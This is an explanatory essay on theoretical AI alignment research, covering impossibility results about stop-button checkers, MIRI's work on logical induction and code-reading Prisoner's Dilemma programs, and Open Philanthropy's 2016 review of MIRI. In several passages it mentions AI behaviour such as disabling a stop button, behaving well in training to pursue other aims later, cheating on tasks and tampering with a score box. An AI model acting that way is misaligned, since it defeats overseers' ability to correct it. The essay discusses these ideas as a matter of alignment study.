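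Carlsmith's plan for the control problem works like an informal reduction. It replaces the problem of building a safe superintelligence with that of building AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts and can then help with the rest. Carlsmith argues that this should be no harder than the original problem, since people who could build a safe superintelligence could also build a safe researcher. But he grants that even a great deal of research at that level may not solve the original problem, or that people may not leave enough time for it. The plan is therefore a less certain reduction than the multiplication formula in the table, which lets anyone who can square numbers multiply them.

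AISI counts impossibility results among the ways theory can make alignment problems more tractable. For example, no program can examine every other program and correctly determine whether it will ever disable its stop button. If such a checker existed, we could take any program *P*, remove its access to the button, and write a new program that runs *P* and then disables the button. The new program would disable the button exactly when *P* stops, so the checker could determine whether *P* stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every *P*. Researchers can therefore give up looking for a checker that is right about every program.

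This result doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", or one that works only for programs designed to be checked. An impossibility result helps most when it shows which assumption researchers have to give up, and here they can drop the requirement that the checker handle every program.

Such results can also extend to harder problems. Some researchers argue from Goodhart's law that no measure can safely stand in for what people want once a powerful system optimises that measure. One reply is that people have no fixed wants, because their wants keep changing. If changing wants are at least as hard to capture in a measure as fixed ones, this makes the problem worse, but whether they are harder to capture is disputed.

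Agreement is valuable only to the extent that the people who agree are independent. A 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety researchers as a close community with its own forums and prizes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports that the study found the community relied heavily on trust and reputation and risked becoming too uniform in its thinking. Funders can instead ask outsiders to review research, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI's work in 2016. Carlsmith also points out that experts in the field still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so a plan to match the "top experts" depends on who picks them.

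### Experiment, proof and argument

Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it. In some areas, researchers have a number to improve, such as a language model's loss, and can see at once whether a change has helped. Some safety work is like this too, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks.

Most natural science is less clear-cut. Biologists have to ask whether an experiment was well designed and what the results mean. Carlsmith thinks people have still been good at judging such work, because they can run more experiments and check mathematics fairly reliably, even without a computer. Progress is harder to judge where these methods are harder to use. Economists often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to settle debates about theories that make no testable predictions.

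He says people have a much weaker record of judging conceptual research, since they can only think and argue about it, and their disagreements last longer. His examples include philosophy, forecasts of the distant future, and parts of alignment research, such as attempts to understand agency, descriptions of how AI might become dangerous, and overall plans for making it safe.

Research can move out of this category. People once discussed only in theory whether a model might behave well in training in order to pursue other aims later, but experimenters can now test parts of that idea on real models. Carlsmith's criterion is whether a test becomes possible before people have to rely on the answer. If nobody can test an idea about superintelligence until one exists, the idea remains conceptual for the purpose of building one safely.

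A single piece of theoretical work often needs more than one kind of check. Readers can check the proof of a theorem about stop buttons, but judging whether the theorem's idealised machine resembles a future AI requires argument and perhaps also experiments on present models.

Carlsmith reports that some people think conceptual research is almost the only alignment work that matters, while others think it hardly matters at all. He expects that building superintelligence safely will require more of it, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build a safe AI that can do research without major conceptual advances. If so, theorists could leave some of the hardest questions until such an AI could help with them.

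### Which standards can theoretical work meet?

In July 2026 Navaie proposed common rules for research on AI safety. He argues that ordinary AI researchers try to show what a system can do and how well it does on average, whereas safety researchers have to show what it will not do, even in the worst case. The essayist Nora Ammann had already asked what should count as evidence in alignment and how to measure progress. Navaie builds on her essays and turns such questions into eight principles:

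- publish the materials that others need to examine the work;
- report failures and conflicts of interest;
- claim no more than the evidence supports;
- have someone independent verify the main claims;
- maintain data and code so that others can use them;
- invite people to attack the result;
- keep a list of assumptions and unknowns;
- say what the result does and does not imply for decisions.

In a pilot, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some substance, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share citing such a check could still be more than a quarter. In a separate trial of his scoring system on eight well-known papers, none kept a structured record of its uncertainties. His table scores independent verification between 0.75 and 1 out of 2 for three of the four groups of papers, although he writes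 that it was near zero in every group. Both samples came from areas such as RLHF, interpretability and attempts to provoke bad behaviour in models. Neither included work on agent foundations, so they don't show how well theorists follow the rules.

Theorists could follow several of the principles more easily than experimenters. A published proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, and outsiders can verify it without access to a company's model. Critics can look for counterexamples, and the theorem's conditions already list some of its assumptions. But none of this shows whether the theorem is relevant to real AI, which is usually the claim that needs checking.

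Navaie asks less of early conceptual work than of research that people will use to justify releasing a system. Researchers doing conceptual work need only label their conjectures, record their uncertainties in a simple form and disclose conflicts of interest. This is sensible for a new idea, since nobody can replicate a definition. But a persuasive theoretical argument can set the direction of a field's research for years, and it would still have to meet only the lightest requirements, because Navaie's stricter rules for claims that steer research apply only to empirical claims.

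*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applies Kuhn's criteria for a good theory to AI research as a whole. A good theory should make correct predictions, be consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, explain more than it was designed to explain, need few assumptions and open up new research. The paper finds that most AI research can't be judged this way because it doesn't aim to produce theories. When a model behaves badly, developers usually adjust the finished model instead of finding out why training produced the behaviour.

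They suggest measuring progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before. Researchers should be able to predict from a training setup what a model will be like, to notice and correct problems during training, and finally to design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Researchers can already predict loss quite well. But nobody yet knows, for instance, what share of the training pictures for each profession should show women if an image generator is to reflect women's real share of that profession. Using the real share in the training pictures is not enough.

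Biderman and colleagues warn that people can have such abilities without understanding anything. A researcher may predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier training runs, or find a good recipe by trying a great many. As an example of a better prediction, they cite one that Charles Darwin made in 1862 after examining an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He reasoned that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach it, and naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Darwin had a reason to expect an insect that nobody had seen, and theorists of control would need similar reasons to say anything reliable about machines that don't exist yet.

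Theoretical work on control can already meet some of Kuhn's criteria for a good theory. Mathematicians can prove that a theory is consistent if an accepted theory is, and anyone can count its assumptions. A theory may also open up new research, but Carnap's inductive logic did that too, and Lakatos still thought it had strayed from its original problem. Correct prediction is the hardest criterion to meet. Theorists can use a theory of why machines resist correction to predict which of today's models will resist and under what conditions, but success would be only indirect evidence about far more capable machines.

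Navaie would add another criterion to Kuhn's, the margin of safety that remains in the worst case. Theory can meet this criterion better than experiment can, because a proof can cover every case that satisfies its assumptions, whereas experimenters can try only some of them. Kuhn thought that scientists could share all his criteria and still disagree about how much each should count, and he knew of no rule that would settle such disagreements. Someone who cares most about correct predictions will prefer experiments on present models, while someone who cares most about the worst case may prefer a theorem about an idealised machine.

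## How does a vague question about control become mathematics?

Philosophers spent centuries asking how anyone could learn what causes what. Some thought only experiments could show it, and others thought nothing could. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others worked out a mathematics of causation, which showed that researchers can sometimes infer causes from observations alone. Engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, described this history and hoped that the control problem would also move from philosophy to mathematics to engineering, piece by piece.

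For example, suppose a gardener notes each morning whether it rained in the night, whether the sprinkler ran and whether the lawn is wet. The sprinkler has a random timer, so over all mornings, knowing whether it rained doesn't help predict whether the sprinkler ran. On wet mornings it does help, because if there was no rain, the sprinkler must have run. If a wet lawn somehow caused both rain and sprinkling, the two would instead be correlated over all mornings but not among the wet ones. So the notes suggest that rain and sprinkling cause the wetness, although nobody ran an experiment. The inference needs assumptions, for instance that two opposite influences haven't happened to cancel out.

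A cartoon that MIRI published with the essay uses a different person to represent each stage: the philosopher Patrick Suppes, then Pearl, then Markus Kalisch, who works on the software. One reader objected that the biologist Sewall Wright had both formalised and solved the problem for the simplest relationships, so the stages don't always need separate people.

The control problem started out vague. MIRI wanted an AI that would be benevolent, would leave room for moral progress and would stay benevolent while rewriting its own code. By 2013 people had turned a few small pieces of the problem into mathematics. Some were toy versions, which Muehlhauser presented as aids to further insight, not as solutions.

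### How MIRI chose its problems

In 2015 Nate Soares explained how MIRI decided what to work on. Its researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance, if they had enormous computing power and wanted the machine to do something very simple. They then kept the problems that people could already do useful mathematics on, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to address, and that people had to solve themselves because leaving them to a machine would be unsafe.

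Soares's example was a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write the program. Computing power wasn't the obstacle, because people did know how to write a program for some other goals. One was to get the best score from an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program could consider every possible explanation of the box's behaviour up to some length, discard those that didn't fit what it had seen, give more weight to the simpler ones that remained, and choose the answers with the best predicted scores. No real computer could do this, but it would work in principle.

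The box has to be indestructible because the program's only goal is a high score. If it could open the box and fix the score at the maximum, that would probably be its best plan. The diamond machine has no box, so it has to estimate how much diamond each plan would produce by looking inside its own model of the world. This is difficult because the explanations in the brute-force method are opaque programs with no part labelled "carbon". Even if the designers could find the carbon, the machine might later discover that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and would then have to recognise diamond in a quite different model.

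In unbounded analysis, researchers study a problem as if computing power were unlimited, to find the difficulties that more power would not remove. Computer chess is the usual precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess because a chess move, unlike a step in a calculation, does not follow necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly. It would follow every possible line of play to its end, mark each ending as a win, loss or draw, and work backwards, assuming that both players always chose their best move. The program would take far too long to run, and a computer did not beat the world champion until 1997. But someone who still agreed with Poe in 1950 would not have understood the problem well enough to write even a bad chess program.

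Soares did not think testing could replace this kind of understanding. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting designs left out the capacitors that human designers would use. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had tested their method on a simulated board, they would probably not have simulated radio waves, and so would have missed this way the method could fail.

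### The cannonball and the rocket

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue about a "rocket alignment problem" to explain how such theory was meant to help with a real machine. It is set in a world where people have learned to build aircraft by trial and error but have neither calculus nor Newton's physics. Beth's group wants to be able to land a rocket on the moon, and is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the earth, passing through its starting point each time. Another character, Alfonso, can't see what this has to do with rockets.

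The cannonball problem is easy with Newton's physics. If we ignore air and mountains, a ball fired horizontally falls about 4.9 metres in the first second, and the earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over about 7.9 kilometres. So a ball fired at 7.9 kilometres per second stays at the same height and returns to its starting point after about 84 minutes. People who can't work this out don't yet have the ideas they would need to plan a rocket's journey to the moon, though this calculation alone isn't enough to get one there.

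*Safety Engineering, Target Selection, and Alignment Theory* applies the same analogy to a sceptic who asks what bad thing happens to a rocket if its builders never develop calculus. Defenders of theory worry that the builders can't work out where the rocket will go. The sceptic instead imagines a pilot who can't add up small corrections quickly enough, and finds this implausible. With AI, the defenders likewise aren't worried that a particular system will fail because it lacks some theorem.

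The analogy makes the case for theory look stronger than it is. Readers already know that Newton's laws exist, that they are short and that they apply to both cannonballs and rockets. Nobody knows whether such laws exist for intelligent machines, or whether MIRI's simplified problems are the right ones to study, as cannonballs are for rocketry. Beth's group also knows where the moon is, while researchers on the control problem have yet to specify precisely what the machine should aim for.

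### Probabilities for unproved statements

One of MIRI's simplified problems was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a partial solution. Its examples included the twin prime conjecture, then unproved, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Yitang Zhang had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. This seems to make the conjecture more likely, but it isn't clear by how much.

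Someone who doesn't know how a coin landed has to look at it, but someone who doesn't know the 87,653rd digit of π only has to think longer, because the definition of π already determines the digit. Machines are often in the second position, for example when they have a program's full code but haven't had time to run it.

Ordinary probability theory has no room for this kind of uncertainty. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that it is true. In logic, "if *A*, then *B*" is false only when *A* is true and *B* is false, so "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" is a mathematical truth. One of the laws of probability is that

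if *A* implies *B*, then Pr(*A*) ≤ Pr(*B*).

A reasoner who obeys this law must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the reasoner must, by the same argument, be sure that it is false. So only someone who already knows all of mathematics can obey the law. I. J. Good recognised the difficulty by 1950. Later writers proposed applying the law only once somebody has proved that *A* implies *B*, but this leaves open which probabilities to use before the proof is found.

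Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as market prices. Each sentence in a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50%, it has to buy or sell that sentence's shares at 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved statements. By day *n*, for example, it might have published every statement with a proof of at most *n* characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

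The traders in this market are computer programs. On day *n*, a trader reads all the prices so far and computes what to buy and sell. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Its orders also have to change without sudden jumps as prices change.

We can judge a trader by valuing its cash and shares in every possible world. A possible world is any way of labeling sentences true or false that doesn't contradict what the theorem prover has published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. It risks losing money only until the theorem prover publishes the statement. After that it gains 50 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the market.

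A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. They adapted the criterion from an older argument for ordinary probability theory, that a rational person's beliefs should never allow a bookmaker to make a guaranteed profit. But that standard is too strict for anyone who doesn't know all of mathematics, since a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the customer can win. The new criterion allows such wins as long as no efficient trader can keep winning forever while risking only a limited amount.

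Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any theorem prover of this kind, a program can compute prices meeting the criterion, and they constructed one. Each day the program adds more traders from a list of all the efficient ones to a single merged trader, which limits their losses and gives each a small fixed weight. The program then looks for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whichever possible world is the real one.

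A result in topology, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, guarantees that such prices exist. If the merged trader wants to buy a share, the program can raise the price, and if it wants to sell, the program can lower it. Because the orders change smoothly, there must be prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the merged trader buys only at $1 and sells only at zero, so it can't make a profit. In practice the program finds prices close enough to these by trying one set after another. The merged trader's total gain always stays below

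1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

The merged trader contains a fixed fraction of every efficient trader, so if any of them could exploit the market, the merged trader would also gain without limit. But the merged trader never gains more than a dollar, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Many useful properties follow because some trader could exploit a market without them. For instance, the price of each sentence must converge, or a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, prices obey the laws of probability.

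Prices can also become accurate long before the theorem prover confirms the statements. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. Each day the market prices the statement that the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on the next input. If the price kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the theorem prover to confirm the statement, and make at least 5 cents. So the daily price must approach $1, however long the program takes to run.

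The market can also price sentences about its own prices. A similar claim for a person would be "you will assign this claim a probability below 80% at ten tomorrow morning". A person who becomes sure that the claim is true, or sure that it is false, makes that belief wrong. In a logical inductor, the prices of such sentences approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether they will fall above or below it. For this to work, traders' orders have to change smoothly with the price, because if a trader could switch from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, there might be no price at which it stopped trading.

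The digits of π show what happens when there is no useful pattern. About one digit in ten seems to be a 7. A trader has enough time on day *n* to compute the *n*th digit, so Garrabrant and colleagues picked digits much further out, at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its fourth value has more digits than anyone could write down. Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents. A trader could sell a share each time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, gaining 5 cents on average. If the price were 6 cents, the trader could buy and gain 4 cents on average. A trader that kept its stakes small enough to survive bad luck would exploit the market. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient method can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common. Much later, when the theorem prover reaches a particular digit, the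 price of the statement about it goes to $1 or zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues had collected 17 properties that people wanted from a method of this kind. They designed the criterion to satisfy only two of them, that a program can compute the probabilities and that nobody can exploit them in practice. Ten others followed from those two, which is good evidence that the definition captures something important. One of the remaining five is that belief in a general law should approach certainty as more cases confirm it. Their method can't satisfy this property, because no computable method can combine it with some of the others.

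They also didn't meet the demand for a method that people could use. The program is hopelessly slow, and they call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". There isn't even a general way to calculate how long to wait for good prices. If there were, we could calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which its price stayed within any chosen distance of $1. We could then take an arbitrary statement and look for a proof while checking whether its price broke this rule. The price of an unprovable statement settles below $1, so it would eventually break the rule. We could thus find out whether any given statement was provable, which logicians have shown to be impossible.

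The criterion also doesn't guarantee anything about a particular day. We could replace the prices for the first billion days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because limited gains don't count as exploitation. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that the way their program updates its beliefs is not very transparent, which is a drawback for an institute that wanted machines people could inspect.

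For the control problem, the most important omission is that the program has no account of goals. It assigns probabilities to sentences but doesn't determine what to do, or even which sentences deserve more thought. A machine could use it to make diamonds or to help people, and the theorem would hold in either case.

### Programs that read each other's code

Muehlhauser thought that another idea, Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", had moved further from philosophy toward engineering. It holds that two people who know they reason alike should cooperate even if each could gain by cheating. The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so two players who consider only this will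 both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies players that are computer programs and can read each other's code. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate and nobody can cheat them, but adding a comment to one copy makes them defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to predict the opponent's move, but if the opponent does the same, neither ever finishes.

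Barasz and colleagues' solution is a program called FairBot. It looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there is one, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

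Löb's theorem settles this. Write □*S* for "there is a proof of *S*". The theorem says that if Peano arithmetic proves □*S* → *S*, then it also proves *S*. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does. The programs' definitions give

□*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.

A proof of "*A* and *B*" would contain a proof of each, so it follows that

□(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).

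By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves "*A* and *B*". Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. The programs can differ, and can even be written in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get 3 points. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They argue that such a program is no more responsive than a cold virus, and people don't feel they owe a virus anything for not making them sicker. Their improved version, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but not with programs that always cooperate.

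This work came closer to engineering than logical induction did. Two of its authors wrote software that checked the results. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) adapted Löb's theorem to programs with limited computing power. FairBot reappears in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which uses the theorem to derive cooperation in the same game.

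These results are still a long way from showing that intelligent machines will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" when asked whether their work implies this. Real opponents rarely exchange their code with perfect reliability, and the search for proofs may take far too long. Also, no program of this kind is best against all the others, because for any two that behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other.

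### What formalisation can leave out

Muehlhauser thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". His example was Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some very sophisticated thinkers had said it completely solved the problem of learning from experience, but he thought it didn't, for fairly subtle reasons. He feared that a mistake of this kind could be fatal in the first AI able to improve itself. Garrabrant and colleagues later gave an example of what Solomonoff induction leaves out. It gives zero probability to sequences that answer every question in arithmetic consistently with Peano's axioms, whereas a logical inductor gives them a positive probability.

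FairBot also leaves out part of Hofstadter's idea, which was that people should cooperate because they know they think alike. Two FairBots instead cooperate because each can read the other's code and prove what it will do.

Another objection, which Jacob Cannell made in the comments on Soares's 2015 post, is that unlimited computing power creates problems that real machines would never have. A machine with more power can predict further ahead, so the number of possible futures explodes and it becomes almost impossible to say which of them are good. He suggested starting with a small model of the world and letting the model and the machine's values grow together, as they do in children. Another commenter thought that the diamond problem had the same fault. A reasoner with unlimited computing power has a single true model of the world, so its designers worry about what happens when that model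 no longer contains carbon atoms. A limited machine would switch between several models. Its designers would still have to make sure that "carbon" meant the same thing in all of them, but building general AI would probably require that anyway.

Soares replied that more computing power can't make a problem harder, because nobody has to use it. This doesn't quite answer the objection, which was that more computing power can lead researchers to look in the wrong place. He had a better answer to Cannell's claim that intelligence consists of countless approximations too complex for formal analysis. He said engineers in the 1970s who built expert systems from large collections of improvised rules could have argued the same thing and been wrong. Pearl and others found the mathematics those engineers lacked, and it replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Cannell answered that it had done so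 in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that in most others improvised rules survived until neural networks replaced them.

Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make a machine model the world at many levels. He expected the programmer to describe an algorithm they understood, but said the answer might instead be "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Developers of today's AI would have to give an answer much closer to the second, but Soares had wanted the theory mainly so that engineers could rely on what they built.

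## What happened when outsiders graded the research?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, which had a budget of about $2 million a year. Donors found MIRI's work hard to judge because it often didn't fit any academic field and few outsiders had the background to assess it. Open Philanthropy therefore arranged a review and later published its conclusions, along with many of the individual reviews.

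MIRI sent Open Philanthropy papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. The review covered five, all from MIRI's work on agent foundations. Four concerned probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, and one concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to learn what another hire might add and partly to avoid a conflict of interest, because one of its four technical advisors, Paul Christiano, had worked with MIRI on earlier papers. The other advisors were Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei.

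Two advisors read each of four papers, and Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Its only reviewers were Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk. They reviewed it after hearing it presented in person. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and why it might make AI safer.

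Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant the agenda was and how much progress MIRI had made on it. The outside reviewers had to estimate how long someone else would need to get similar results. The advisors had to say whether each paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and, supposing it did, how much progress the paper made toward overcoming that obstacle. The advisors could therefore credit MIRI with progress on a problem they thought unimportant.

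### What the reviewers found

The reviewers on the whole found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to its advisors, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

The advisors generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to AI that transformed society within 20 years. That outcome looks much more likely now than it did in 2016, so their opinion matters more, but this doesn't show that it was right. Open Philanthropy called its own judgement of the research's relevance particularly tentative, and some advisors thought that versions of the research could be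 very valuable if MIRI pursued them well.

The paper that impressed people most, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that updates itself. Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe, and the new version must follow the same rule. Gödel showed that a strong enough logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply prove that its own reasoning is trustworthy and give the new version the same reasoning. Fallenstein and Kumar used a series of levels instead. Each level makes a slightly stronger assumption about infinite sets than the one below, so it can prove that the lower level is consistent. A program that starts at level *n* can approve a successor at level *n* − 1, and so on down. They implemented this in a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs.

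In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that the method had not been tried on any actual self-updating program. One advisor called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was "really unexcited" about it as safety research because they expected real AI to rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs. The other advisor also doubted that the obstacle would trouble practical systems, but thought the paper was about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed.

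Reviewers could disagree widely even about how hard a result was to prove. Another paper gave a method for predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One outside reviewer wrote that any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct argument, and found gaps in the paper's proof. They also disagreed about whether the problem was new. The first knew of no other work on unlimited delays, while the second cited a 2013 paper whose main theorem already allowed for them.

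### A verdict that MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them. Soares (2016) published his predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, as odds that outside reviewers would call each paper bad, middling or good.

| Subject of the paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating software | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |
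| Consistent probabilities for unproved statements | 20% | 60% | 20% | Correct, but not very interesting |
| Predicting slow computations | 35% | 57% | 8% | Little new, with gaps in the proof |
| Approximating hard computations | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

The odds in the "good" column add up to less than one paper in four, and reviewers clearly admired one. Soares predicted the details less well. He had given the paper they admired only a 10% chance and said he would be quite surprised if anyone found the result on slow computations incorrect. He accepted that the proof of that result was "a bit lax", and one of its authors published the missing steps. MIRI had also submitted a paper on how reasoners can predict one another, which Soares gave at least a 40% chance, but Open Philanthropy did not include it in the review.

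MIRI had also said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work with its researchers. If that is true, the verdict is weak evidence of how much progress MIRI made. Suppose we think it 50% likely that MIRI made substantial progress, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it had and 90% of the time if it hadn't. Learning that they were unimpressed then lowers the probability only to 47%.

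But any research group could say this about its critics, and donors can't check the 80%. Soares did say he would have been very surprised by a review from an advisor who understood exactly why MIRI cared about unproved statements, understood the paper, and still thought it had no bearing on the problem. None of the published reviews quite fits that description. The advisor who read the paper on consistent probabilities thought it did little to prevent dangerous reasoning, but added that they had very possibly misjudged the result.

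Eliezer Yudkowsky had explained beforehand why he didn't expect good safety research to look difficult. In his example, people start out joking that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch. They make progress when they see that making a machine indifferent to being switched off is an unsolved problem, and again when someone proposes a solution, even a bad one. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had proposed one similar to setting *b* equal to *a* in the stop-button example. Yudkowsky said that it failed completely, but that anyone who knew about it would also know they had to repair it before building the machine. He expected that the ideas people eventually use would take about three paragraphs to explain, and that most reviewers would think they could have come up with them.

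Some valuable ideas take only three paragraphs to explain, which is a fair objection to grading research by its difficulty. But many worthless ideas are just as short, so a reviewer who ignores difficulty needs another way to tell the two apart.

In his reply, Soares agreed with much of the criticism. He said that neither the paper on consistent probabilities nor the one on slow computations was particularly compelling by itself. The method in the first kept probabilities consistent with known logical relations, so the probabilities of two statements that can't both be true never added up to more than 1. The method in the second learned from patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in π. MIRI was interested in the fact that the obvious ways of doing these two things didn't work together, and its attempts to combine them had led to logical induction. Soares had counted the two papers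 as a single result, but the reviewers graded them separately.

Some objections had answers in the papers. One reviewer asked why a paper hadn't used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper includes an example in which that method fails. In the example, each long run of results copies a single coin toss. By the end of a run of heads, the method gives heads a probability close to 1, although the coin was fair.

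He thought the main disagreement was instead that he was more pessimistic than the advisors about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. Reading the papers more carefully wouldn't have settled either question.

In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), Owen Cotton-Barratt called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He thought that stating a problem in technical terms can be the important step, even if the solution is then easy, and that filling in the details of an established field is much quicker than founding a new one. He found it plausible that MIRI had matched some of the most talented doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford, but thought the wording suggested a much lower standard. In the discussion that followed, he accepted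 that the reviewers had considered more than the difficulty of the solutions. For example, one had asked why MIRI's definition of consistent probabilities was the right one to study.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Because of its doubts about the research, it gave $500,000 instead. It made the grant because it was unsure of its own assessment, wanted more people working on AI risk, and gave MIRI credit for having written about the control problem in depth since 2001. Part of the money also compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. The amount therefore doesn't show how much Open Philanthropy thought the five results were worth.

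Dewey explained in a 2017 essay why his 100 hours had not convinced him. The best case he could make for MIRI's approach was that people may be unable to correct an advanced AI once it is powerful enough, and that designers without a satisfactory account of how it should reason will probably make mistakes, some of them catastrophic. He accepted much of this, but he knew of no one who had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to find or fix a fault in a real AI system. His examples were Solomonoff induction and AIXI, which extends Solomonoff induction to choosing actions. He also thought that engineers might make AI safe enough by training it to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help at about 20% if researchers did little other work on alignment, and about 10% otherwise.

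Few AI researchers supported the theory, and Dewey counted this against it, although he knew that such evidence can mislead. A few philosophers who had seriously studied MIRI's work on rational decisions had persuaded him that it was a very significant step forward, yet far fewer professional philosophers had taken it up than he would have expected. He blamed social barriers and poor communication. He was less willing to explain AI researchers' lack of support this way, because he knew of no similar group of experts who had studied the theory and been won over. His advisors had discussed it with him at length and remained doubtful.

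Soares answered that any machine that reasons about the physical world has to deal with questions it hasn't had time to work out, so understanding how to do this should help people prevent many different failures. He said MIRI didn't choose problems by imagining a particular disaster and asking which theorem would prevent it. He compared early mistakes in AI design to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security holes in programs. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that researchers already used, and that Shannon and Turing were better examples of useful theory. Dewey had mentioned Turing too, and he and Soares agreed that basic science can prove useful, but not on whether MIRI's work was likely to.

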